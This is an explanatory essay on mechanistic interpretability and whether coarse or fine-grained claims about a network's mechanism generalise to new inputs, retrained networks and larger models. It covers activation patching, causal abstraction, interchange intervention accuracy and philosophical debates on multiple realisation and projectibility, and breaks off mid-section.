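# Coarse and fine mechanistic claims about neural networks, and which of them carry over to new cases

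## What makes a claim about a network's mechanism coarse or fine, and what does it mean for it to carry over?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines and alters the computation inside a trained neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but they don't write the computation by hand. Training produces it by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Anyone with access to the network can read these weights, but hardly anyone can tell what they do together. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a standard for understanding: people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

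Mechanistic claims are statements about the internal computation by which a network produces a behaviour, and they vary greatly in detail. The claim that a language model keeps track of which object belongs to whom is coarse, because it doesn't specify which parts of the network do this. The claim that three attention heads, out of more than a hundred, copy a person's name to the end of a sentence is fine-grained, because it names particular small parts. Either claim may be true of the network and prompts used to establish it, but not of other prompts, the same network after more training, or a different network. The amount of detail in a claim may affect whether it stays true in these new cases.

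### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, several components compute results from the vector and add them back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes one stream for each token position and compares it to an addressable memory that components read from and write to.

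The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. At a given token, it computes how much weight to put on each earlier token, then brings over a mixture of information from the heavily weighted ones. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function and contributes the result to what the block writes back. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this field, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and close to 37,000 MLP neurons.

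Neurons and heads are poor units of meaning. Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. Heads are often polysemantic too. Whole layers seem too coarse to match a network's natural divisions, yet some representations appear to span several layers.

Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for something recognisable such as a part of speech. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activity vector as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. In practice the rewriting is never exact, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. There are also other possible ways to break up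 the activity, according to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. So a claim about "feature 4,117" is fine-grained, but the part it names exists only relative to one trained autoencoder.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

The simplest experiment on a network's parts is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what the network loses. An experimenter can set the part's output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or substitute its output on an unrelated input. After an experimenter ablates an attention head, later components partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. A small effect may therefore mean that the head did little, or that other components compensated for its removal.

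Activation patching is more selective. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capitals. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores all its internal activity. A second run, with "Germany" in place of "France", gives "Berlin". In a third run, the experimenter uses the Germany sentence again but overwrites one component's activity with its stored value from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends on.

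Copying a part's value from an intact run into a disrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs the part.

Researchers who repeat this over many parts can assemble a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes when one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. A circuit is any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that this definition depends on the method, since different ways of drawing the graph, choosing edges and measuring faithfulness (how closely the circuit reproduces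 what the full network does) yield different circuits.

Two tasks appear often in this research. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to" with the name that has occurred only once, "Anna". In entity tracking, the model reads where several objects are, for instance that the apple is in box C and the key is in box F, and must later report what a given box contains.

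A patching result supports less than people tend to conclude from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the activity at some layer and the model then declines a request it would have granted. This shows that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would extend to a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards.

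A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. The figure is rough because the study graded claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which people use loosely. The study attributes the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. One pattern it lists is wording that extends a finding from a single set of inputs to other inputs.

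### Causal abstraction

A list of heads, however faithful, is still no account of what the heads compute. For that, a researcher proposes a high-level causal model, a small diagram of variables with a rule for each, as the algorithm that the network follows. The researcher also needs a mapping, which assigns each high-level variable to a place or direction in the network. (Papers often call the mapping an "alignment", a word with another meaning in AI safety.) The theory of causal abstraction supplies the test. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model and i for an intervention on the network. Let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the high-level model, and let τ translate a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

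τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

There are two ways to get from an intervention to a high-level outcome, and both must give the same outcome. One is to alter the network, run it and translate the result. The other is to translate the alteration and run the diagram with it.

Trained networks rarely pass this test perfectly, so researchers report how often they pass. An interchange intervention is activation patching on the network and on the diagram at once. It takes a base input and a source input, and gives one variable the value it would have had on the source while everything else proceeds from the base. Interchange intervention accuracy, in the definition that Geiger and colleagues give, is the share of these swaps in which the network's output is what the high-level model predicts:

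IIA = E over i drawn from P of 1[ out(τ(Run(L with i))) = out(Run(H with ω(i))) ].

The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ, and E is the average over swaps that the experimenter draws from the distribution P. P is easy to overlook, but it matters because an accuracy of 0.9 on one population of inputs does not imply the same accuracy on another.

### One swap, worked by hand

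Geiger and colleagues explain the theory with a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have also used to test abstract thought in infants and chimpanzees. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d. The correct output is "true" when a=b and c=d are both true or both false. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, S (true if a=b) and T (true if c=d), and outputs "true" if they agree.

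In the base input *circle, circle, square, circle*, the first pair matches and the second does not, so S is true, T is false and the output is false. In the source input *square, circle, circle, circle*, S is false and T is true, and the output is again false. If S takes its value from the source and the rest of the base stays the same, S and T are both false, so they agree and the high-level model predicts "true". This swap is a good test because neither input produces that answer on its own, so a network that merely carried over the source's final answer would fail.

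A hand-built network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows the other half of the test. It solves the same task and is small enough to check on paper. A slightly simplified version codes a circle as 1 and a square as 0. Two neurons compute max(0, a−b) and max(0, b−a). Both are zero exactly when a=b, and their sum, u, is the distance between a and b. Two more neurons do the same for c and d, with sum v. The network then computes y = |u−v| − 0.99u − 0.99v and answers "true" if y is zero or less.

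Here, the mapping assigns S to the first two neurons and T to the other two. On the base input, u is 0 and v is 1, so y is 0.01 and the answer is "false". On the source input, the first two neurons hold 0 and 1. Copying those two values into the base run changes u to 1. Then y is 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

A real experiment uses many such swaps. Suppose an experimenter makes 200 swaps of "a=b" in a network that already solves the task. The base and source differ on whether a=b in 100 of them, so the answer should reverse. They agree in the other 100, so the answer should stay the same. The counts below are invented.

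| Where the experimenter swaps | Right when the answer should stay | Right when the answer should reverse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place that carries "a=b" | 98 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 184/200 = 0.92 |
| A place with no effect on the answer | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100/200 = 0.50 |
| Chance level (coin-flipping) | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | about 0.50 |

An accuracy of 0.92 therefore covers 84% of the distance between chance and perfection. The baseline depends on the choice of inputs, so an accuracy reported without it is close to uninformative. If the experimenter drew each object at random from three shapes instead of two, base and source would agree on "a=b" in five cases out of nine, and a useless place would score 0.56. If 95% of the swaps were of the kind that should change nothing, a useless place would score 0.95.

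The row for a place with no effect describes something that can easily happen. A network might work out the whole answer directly from the four objects and also hold, somewhere else, an unused record of whether a=b. It would answer every question correctly, and a classifier trained on its internal activity would find the record. Swapping the record would do nothing. (With a sufficiently contorted mapping even this network counts as following the two-step algorithm, which is one form of the problem that mappings are not unique.)

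Variables are harder to locate in trained networks than in hand-built ones. When researchers trained a network on hierarchical equality, they found no set of whole neurons that represented "a=b". They had to rotate the coordinates of a hidden layer to find the algorithm's variables, which were directions spanning many neurons.

### Two senses of "coarse"

One explanation can be "higher" or "lower" level than another in at least two senses, and a small example from Geiger and colleagues shows the difference. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers, say 7 and 4. One neuron computes max(0, 7−4) = 3, another max(0, 4−7) = 0, a third 7+4 = 11, and the output is half their sum, 7.

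We can simplify this network in steps. First, we drop the third neuron and let the output rule use the sum 7+4 directly. Next, we merge the remaining two neurons into one unit, whose value is the pair (3, 0). Finally, we replace the pair with a yes or no value that records whether the first input is at least as large as the second. The output rule becomes "if yes, give the first input; if no, give the second". They prove that every coarsening that respects a mapping breaks down into these operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging the values of a variable.

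Merging the two neurons makes the part larger without adding to the description of what it does, whereas merging the values turns arithmetic on neurons into a recognisable step, a comparison. A claim can therefore be coarse in the size of the part it names without being coarse in how abstractly it describes the computation, or the reverse. "Layer 9 matters for this task" names a large part and no algorithm. "This one direction in layer 9 carries the truth value of a=b" names a very small part and describes it abstractly. "The network compares each pair and then compares the results" is abstract and names no part. Evidence that claims about layers carry over better than claims about neurons therefore wouldn't establish whether claims about algorithms carry over better than either.

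Claims can also be coarser or finer within each sense. Two people may both say that a circuit consists of the same twelve heads, but one may mean the heads with all their outgoing connections and the other the heads with only a short list of connections. Makou and colleagues scored circuits both ways. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections that the discovery method had picked, because the higher score included work done along the other connections.

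Descriptions of algorithms can also be more or less specific. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two count and look for duplicates. From each procedure they produced 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. They then scored pairs of procedures from 0 to 1, with a high score if the resulting models' internal activity was hard to tell apart. Pairs of different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure averaged 0.01. Two networks may therefore both fit the coarser claim "it sorts" when only one fits the finer claim "it sorts in descending order."

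### What it takes for a claim to survive

An algorithm claim is about the steps a network uses to compute something, wherever in the network they happen. A location claim is about which parts of a particular network carry out a given step. Most findings combine the two, but a second network could use the same steps in different parts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it could mean for two models to have "the same circuit". A typical result is a list of heads, such as layer 3, head 1 and layer 4, head 2. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so even when two models have the same architecture and training data, there is no reason to expect head 1 to do the same job in both.

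Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models might correspond. The least demanding is function, which requires only that some heads in each model do the same job, wherever they are. Position is more demanding, and can be absolute ("layer 3") or relative ("about halfway up"). The other three are when the mechanism appears in training, how it relates to other parts of the model, and where it lies in the geometry of the weights. A claim about function is an algorithm claim or close to one, and a claim about position is a location claim. A claim about relations falls somewhere between. For example, "a head of this kind always feeds a head of that kind" constrains how the heads are connected without specifying where they are.

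The distinction matters when interpreting reports that a mechanism "survived" some change. For example, the network in the table above, where the chosen place scored 0.92, might be trained further. Repeating the swaps at the old place then gives 0.55, barely above chance, but a new search finds a different direction, in another layer, that scores 0.90. (These numbers are also invented.) The algorithm claim carries over to the retrained network, but the location claim does not. Both "the mechanism survived" and "the mechanism moved" would be fair descriptions, but a monitor built to read "a=b" from the old place would fail.

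The two kinds of survival also differ as evidence. If the old mapping still works without adjustment, a prediction has come true. A new mapping has to be found by searching, and a powerful enough search can fit a pattern that exists only in the inputs used for it. Geiger and colleagues warn in their paper on computational explanation that the variable a method locates may be present only on that narrow set of inputs. A new mapping should therefore at least score well on swaps that were not used to find it. A failed search does not prove that the algorithm is gone, because the search may have covered the wrong layer or allowed only the wrong kind of mapping.

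Philosophers have long asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, and Nelson Goodman gave the question its best-known modern form in 1955. Every emerald anyone has examined is green. A thing is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards (the date used in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson 2011). Every emerald examined so far fits that description equally well, yet nobody expects blue emeralds in 2030. Simplicity doesn't explain the difference, because which term seems simpler depends on the terms a speaker starts with. If "bleen" means blue before that date and green afterwards, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue until 2030, then bleen" and find it the more complicated term. Goodman called categories like "green" projectible, meaning that observed cases give reason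 to expect the same in unobserved ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) recounts that Goodman tried to find a purely logical difference between "green" and "grue", failed, and turned to entrenchment, the established place of some terms in scientific practice.

Interpretability has few entrenched terms and no long record of which of its categories project to new cases. "Head 1 of layer 3" is a good category for predicting what one network will do later but, by Trott's argument, a poor one for predicting anything about a sibling network. "The part that compares a with b" may do better across networks. It may also turn out to be grue-like, picking out a real comparison on the tested prompts and something else on other prompts. Hu and colleagues suspect that the more abstract description is often the stable one, while the particular components vary. Philosophers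 call this multiple realisation, where different mechanisms carry out the same function. Hu and colleagues treat their suspicion as something to test anew under each change of conditions, and allow that the finer description may sometimes be more stable.

### The changes a claim may have to survive

People want to know what a system will do in new settings and after further learning, as Geiger and colleagues observe of computational explanations generally. Hardly anyone wants to explain only one fixed set of responses from one network at one moment. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, which is a convenient way to see what each kind of change leaves fixed.

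The network itself doesn't change when it receives new inputs, so an experimenter can test the same mapping again. Suppose the hierarchical equality network, studied on circles and squares, now receives arrows pointing up or down. The claim carries over if the network processes the arrows through the same comparison steps and swapping "a=b" still has the predicted effect. Correct answers on new inputs are weak evidence about the mechanism, because the network might handle arrows by a separate route and still get them right.

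Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained network, changes the weights but keeps the layout. Layer 9, head 6 is still there afterwards, and fine-tuning starts from the weights it already had. So we can test both whether the old mapping still works and whether a new one does, and the gap between the two scores measures how far the mechanism has moved.

Retraining a network from another random start changes only the initial weights and keeps the architecture and data the same. This is about the smallest difference two separately trained networks can have, but it is enough that head numbers no longer correspond between them. The coordinates of the residual stream may not match either. A claim about location therefore has to be restated in relative terms before anyone can test it in the second network, while a claim about an algorithm can keep its wording and needs only a new mapping to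 the network's components.

A larger model has more layers, more heads and usually a wider residual stream, so a location in the smaller model may have no counterpart in the larger one. Layer 9 is three quarters of the way through a 12-layer model but near the start of an 80-layer one. A researcher who wants to apply a claim about location to a larger model must first decide whether to match layers by their number from the input or by their fraction of the total depth.

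## Why might coarser claims carry over better, and why might they not?

Philosophers were debating which level of description of minds and brains carries over to new cases long before researchers began patching transformers. If people, octopuses and perhaps machines can share a psychological state, a finding about one of them may hold for the others, however different they are inside. Otherwise, each kind of brain needs its own psychological theory.

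### Pain, pegs and programs

In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a particular brain state. In the central passage, which Kim (1992) quotes in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, he says that a defender of the theory has to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could never occur in a creature unable to feel pain. Putnam thought that there was no such state and that different physical states realise pain in different animals. This is called multiple realisation.

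In 1974, Jerry Fodor turned this into a general argument about the "special sciences", meaning every science except physics. Fodor held that reducing psychology to physics requires matching each psychological category with a physical category that figures in physical laws. If pain is one state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, its only match is a list of alternatives, and Fodor denied that such a varied list is a physical category. Psychology therefore keeps its own categories and laws, which hold across creatures that a physicist would describe quite differently.

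The best-known illustration of why coarser claims might carry over better is Putnam's 1975 example of a peg and a board, which *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) retells. A round peg one inch in diameter won't pass through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal, because the hole's sides are only about 0.71 inches long. This explanation depends only on the shapes and on both objects being solid and rigid, so it works for steel, wood or glass. A physicist could also explain why a particular metal peg won't pass through the hole in a particular wooden board by listing every particle in both, but would have to start again for a glass peg.

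Block thinks the finer particle account has advantages too. It explains why the peg is rigid, and it covers cases where the peg crumbles or the board breaks. He makes the same point about a computer that produces an error. If a bug in the program caused the error, that explanation carries over to any hardware that runs the program. But vibration can also cause errors, and only a description of the hardware can explain those. That description may carry over to machines that run very different programs.

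Both examples are a little too easy, as Block admits in a note. The peg result follows from geometry, and once someone has stated the program and the error exactly, it is trivial that the program leads to the error. The examples prove that a coarse explanation *can* hold across materials, but they give no reason to expect that an empirical generalisation about minds will.

### Stability, proportionality and conditional irrelevance

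James Woodward, a philosopher of science, has developed three notions for judging when it helps to leave detail out. On his account, X causes Y if, in at least some background conditions, an intervention on X (a change made from outside) would change Y. Activation patching applies the same idea to networks. Many claims about one event can pass this test, and Woodward compares them by further standards in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018).

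Stability is the range of background conditions under which a causal claim remains true. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) discusses one of Woodward's examples, an imagined gene that makes people seek danger. The claim that this gene causes bungee-jumping holds only for people who can afford to bungee-jump and live near a place that offers it, while the claim that it causes risk-taking holds almost anywhere, because nearly every place offers some way to take risks.

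A cause is proportional to its effect when it includes what makes a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. In an example from Stephen Yablo that Woodward adopts, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. Both "the scarlet target caused the pecking" and "the red target caused the pecking" are true, but the second is more proportional because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

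The third notion, conditional irrelevance, bears most directly on whether a coarse claim will carry over. Woodward gives the example of a gas in *Downward Causation and Levels*. The energies of the molecules affect the pressure, but once we fix the temperature, it makes almost no further difference how the energy is divided among them. Chemists can likewise ignore the forces inside an atomic nucleus once they know a few facts about it, such as its mass and charge.

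Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, states the condition in terms of probability. Let b be the exact motion of the water molecules in a kettle, B the fact that the water is at 100°C, and A the fact that it boils. Then

P(A | b) > P(A), but P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

Taken alone, the motion of the molecules makes boiling more likely. Given the temperature, it adds nothing.

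When this condition holds, a coarse claim stays true under a class of changes. The prediction still holds however the molecules are rearranged, as long as the temperature stays the same. But this applies only to the effect in question. Robertson imagines a window that breaks if a rock weighs more than 5 kg. Above that threshold, the rock's exact weight doesn't affect whether the window breaks, though it may still affect how it breaks.

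Also, the condition often holds only approximately. Robertson's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A pattern called a glider crosses the grid diagonally at a steady speed, so its present position is normally enough to predict its later one. The prediction fails if debris lies in the glider's path, and you can tell whether any does only from the detailed state of the grid. A coarse claim may therefore work well for a long time and then fail for a reason that can't be expressed in its terms.

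### Kim's argument from jade

Conditional irrelevance describes what it means for a coarse claim to hold across different realisations, but it doesn't explain why we should expect the claim to hold in one that nobody has examined. Kim argued that we have no reason to expect this when the realisations are truly diverse.

His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, so "jade is green" seems very well confirmed. They then recheck their records and discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, even though every piece was a positive instance of "jade is green". Kim concludes that jade is not, in Goodman's term, projectible.

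Block retells the argument with diseases. Suppose records show that ibuprofen helped all 50,000 people with arthritis who took it. Each of these people also falls into the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. It would follow that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus. That is absurd, so the mixed category can't be projectible.

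One objection is that any category can be split this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, but this doesn't undermine "emeralds are green". Kim replies that the problem is a difference between the two groups, not the use of "or" to describe them. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter, so evidence about one group is evidence about the other. Jadeite and nephrite, however, differ in microstructure, on which many of a mineral's properties depend.

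Kim then applies the argument to pain. As a matter of natural law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states that realise pain. Fodor said that the list of those states is too varied to appear in scientific laws. But if pain is equivalent to being in one of the listed states, it should be unfit for laws too. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. The regularity holds because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it in Martians whose brains are wired differently. If Fodor maintains that pain is a legitimate scientific category, he has to explain why the list is not, and without an explanation his argument against reduction fails.

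Kim concludes that there is no general science of pain, only a science of human pain, another of reptile pain, and so on for each physical type of creature. He thinks human psychology is possible only because human brains happen to be similar enough.

The jade example is persuasive partly because the sample happened to include only one of the two minerals. If the records had covered both, they would have supported "jade is green" for both. Kim could answer that we would then have two confirmed laws, one for each mineral, and still no reason to expect a third mineral to be green. This matters for pain because nobody can list all its possible realisations in advance.

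The premise that the realisations have nothing relevant in common is more vulnerable. Kim takes it from his opponents, who had stressed how wildly varied the realisations of pain might be. He needs it because he accepts that a category with similar members is projectible however many ways there are to divide it. So his argument shows only that if the realisations differ in ways that matter to the effect, evidence from one is no guide to another. It doesn't settle how much they differ, which is the subject of Block's reply.

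### Block on selection and design

Block says that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that performs a given function. He calls this the Disney Principle, after the Walt Disney films in which teacups think and talk. In the real world, anything that can think needs more structure than a teacup. The limits are loose for a simple function such as an "and" gate, a device that gives a signal only when both its inputs do. People could build one from electronics or from cats, mice and cheese. The limits may be tight for thinking, and Block guesses that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. He also suggests that there may be only two workable designs for a thinker, one that follows explicit rules and one that adjusts the connections in a large network.

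Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also produce similarities. Children taught fractions by different teachers and methods end up with much the same understanding. Many kinds of pens resist dissolving in ink because their makers design them that way. But Block thinks such forces alone produce only shallow similarities, so there is no deep science of pens.

The two factors have a stronger effect together. Selection and design can only produce what the laws of nature allow, and those laws allow few ways to perform a complex function. Eyes, for example, have evolved more than once, but every eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough for that. Unrelated eyes should therefore resemble each other in their general principles of operation and, to a smaller extent, in their materials. The materials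 can vary more because selection acts only on whether the eye does its job. For these reasons, Block expects both multiple realisation and some similarity among the realisations.

He then divides the properties of a psychological state into two groups. "D properties" (for design and Disney) come from selection, learning or design working within natural limits. "Realisation properties" are peculiarities of what the state is made of. For example, during the Second World War, airmen in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work as their sinuses expanded. After an amputation, some people feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because the brain areas that receive signals from the cheek and hand are next to each other. Block thinks Kim is right about such properties, because we have little reason to expect either effect in a creature with a differently built brain.

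Block's main example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of extending a response from one thing to another falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. For example, someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will reach for another that looks like it. The same curve fitted pigeons' responses to colours and people's responses to Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build this curve into it. Block would expect to find it in the next evolved animal and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

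It is risky to decide by reasoning alone which properties belong in which group, because evolutionary stories are easy to invent and often conflict. For example, evolution might make pain distracting so that an animal attends to the cause, but it might also let an animal ignore pain, since someone running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle. The Disney Principle partly avoids this difficulty, since natural limits can produce a similarity whether or not selection favoured it.

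Block concludes that projectibility is a matter of degree and depends on which property we want to project. Perception is a good category for predicting how an animal generalises but a poor one for predicting where it would feel a missing limb. Even jade supports some projection, because a stone can have jade's appearance in only a limited number of ways. A million green pieces of jadeite therefore give us a little reason to expect nephrite to be green.

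Block's reply targets the weakest premise of Kim's argument, but he admits that he has no measure of how tight the natural limits are and that there is probably no science of all possible perception. His best example is also unusual, because one can derive Shepard's curve largely by thinking about what a perceiver needs, which is true of few findings in psychology. The reply therefore works best for properties that a task nearly requires. Other properties have to be checked case by case, and one way to do this is to study networks trained separately on the same task, such as modular addition (clock-face arithmetic).

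### Godman on shared history

Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, argues that selection supports too few predictions. If we define an eye as whatever evolution has selected for detecting light, we can predict that the next eye will detect light, but not much else. Scientists want categories that support many predictions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Godman takes the point from John Stuart Mill, who contrasted horses with white horses. Horses have countless things in common beyond the features by which we recognise them, but white horses share nothing more than that except their colour.

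This is a sound objection to selection alone, and Block had already granted that it produces only shallow similarities when nothing else is at work. It is still an open question whether natural limits add enough to support many predictions.

Godman instead appeals to shared history. The wings of moths and eagles are what biologists call analogous. They evolved separately and have little in common beyond their use in flight. The wings of two moths are homologous, meaning they come from a common ancestor, so if we discover something new about one, we have good reason to expect it in the other. Homology therefore supports far more predictions than analogy.

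However, shared history isn't enough to defend multiple realisation in biology. In most four-limbed animals, toes separate because the cells between them die during development, but in newts and salamanders they separate because they grow at different rates. Marc Ereshefsky, a philosopher of biology, offered this as a case of one inherited feature with two mechanisms. Godman replies that when the mechanism changes, most of the other similarities disappear too. Common descent supported so many predictions partly because it preserved the mechanism.

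Godman finds a better case of multiple realisation in culture. Communities in northeastern Brazil recognise an illness called *peito aberto*, or open chest, which they believe affects women who feel compassion for many people while suppressing their own anger. A healer diagnoses it by measuring a string against the patient's forearm and then trying to close the string around her chest. People pass this knowledge on through conversation, stories, gestures and healers' tools. An anthropologist can learn about the illness from any of these and apply the result to the others, because each generation has copied the content from the last and the physical medium made no difference. Godman defends multiple realisation only for cultural traditions of this kind, and she doubts that her defence extends to pain, eyes or thought.

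A broader category covers more cases but supports fewer predictions about each. Buddhists everywhere share some commitments and rites, for example, but a scholar can predict much more about followers of Soto Zen, a single school within Buddhism, than about Buddhists in general.

Godman's distinction suggests that even quite detailed similarities may persist after fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned network starts with the original's mechanisms. Two networks trained separately from random weights have no common ancestor, so what they share has to come from the architecture, the data and the demands of the task.

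### Breadth and guidance

In the examples so far, such as the step from bungee-jumping to risk-taking, a coarser description made the claim more stable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a more specific description can also do this. Cholesterol comes in a low-density and a high-density form, and only the low-density form is a major risk for heart disease. The claim that high cholesterol causes heart disease therefore fails for people whose cholesterol is high because of the high-density form. The claim that high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease avoids this problem because it specifies the form on which the effect depends.

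Woodward's condition explains why the coarser claim failed. Two patients may have the same total cholesterol but different risks, because one has mostly the low-density form and the other has mostly the high-density form. So the total does not make further detail irrelevant, and any rule based on it will fail when the mixture changes.

Blanchard and colleagues call the two kinds of stability breadth and guidance. One claim is broader than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other holds, and in some others. "Thrombosis causes pulmonary embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes pulmonary embolisms", because pregnancy, smoking and birth control pills all cause embolisms only by causing thrombosis. A claim is more guiding than another if it states conditions that the other omits. The cholesterol claims apply to the same cases of heart disease, so neither is broader.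 The specific one is better because it excludes the cases where the cause would have no effect.

We can repair an unreliable claim by finding a coarser claim that has fewer exceptions, or by keeping the claim and writing the exceptions into it. If the claim is "this gene causes bungee-jumping", the first repair gives "this gene causes risk-taking", and the second gives "where bungee-jumping is cheap and nearby, this gene causes bungee-jumping".

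Sometimes a claim can't be both broad and reliable. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. It cures some patients with another variant and harms others, and nobody can state in manageable terms which patients it will cure and which it will harm. "The treatment causes recovery" covers everyone the treatment could cure. "Among patients with the first variant, the treatment causes recovery" leaves out some of them, but a doctor can rely on it without hurting anyone. Which claim is better depends on whether missed cures or harmed patients matter more.

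### Do these standards pick out a level?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that stability and proportionality together don't identify the right amount of detail. On Woodward's account, causes and effects are variables, and almost anything with at least two possible values counts as a variable, so some very strange variables qualify.

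In the pigeon example, the cause could have two values, scarlet and cyan, and the effect could be pecking or not pecking. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect. Woodward's original definition of proportionality required only this. "Red or not red" meets this requirement no better, so the definition gives no reason to prefer the coarser description.

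We might also require a good cause to cover every way the effect could come about. "Red" would then be a better cause than "scarlet or cyan", but a worse one than "a red target, or food, or a tickle under the chin, or an electric current in the cerebellum", since all of these would make the pigeon peck. By the same rule, a rise in the number of foxes would be a worse explanation for a shortage of rabbits than a list that also included floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes.

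Stability does not solve the problem. The long list depends on more background conditions than "red" does. Red works only in good light, for example, while the smell of food may need moving air. But we can write each condition into the list beside the item that needs it. The list then covers every complete situation in which the pigeon would peck. It is perfectly proportional and never fails, but it explains almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked today. Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward needs a further restriction on variables. It might come from metaphysics, as a list of natural properties, or from practical interests, such as which variables people can manipulate.

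Woodward accepts that his earlier definition was inadequate. He now judges proportionality by how fully a claim captures the conditions under which the effect varies. "Scarlet or cyan" does badly because it leaves out every other colour. He also insists that an explanation counts only once someone has given it. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of the electrons involved. An explanation may have been implicit in that theory, but nobody had worked it out. Stability and proportionality are standards for choosing among explanations that people can state, so they don't apply to the complete catalogue of pigeon situations, which nobody could state.

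This rules out the catalogue, but it less clearly rules out the four-item list, which anyone can write down. Kim's argument gives a better reason to reject the list, since thousands of pecks at red targets are no evidence about what a pigeon will do when someone tickles its chin. So perhaps the missing restriction is projectibility. If so, there is no general formula for the right level, because we can only find out which categories are projectible by learning what their members have in common. This fits Woodward's view that the facts sometimes favour a coarser explanation and sometimes a finer one.

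### Survival and content

One advantage of coarse claims has nothing to do with how the world is arranged. If one claim follows from another, it is at least as probable. Compare three claims about minerals:

P(all jade is green) ≤ P(all jadeite is green) ≤ P(all jadeite is coloured).

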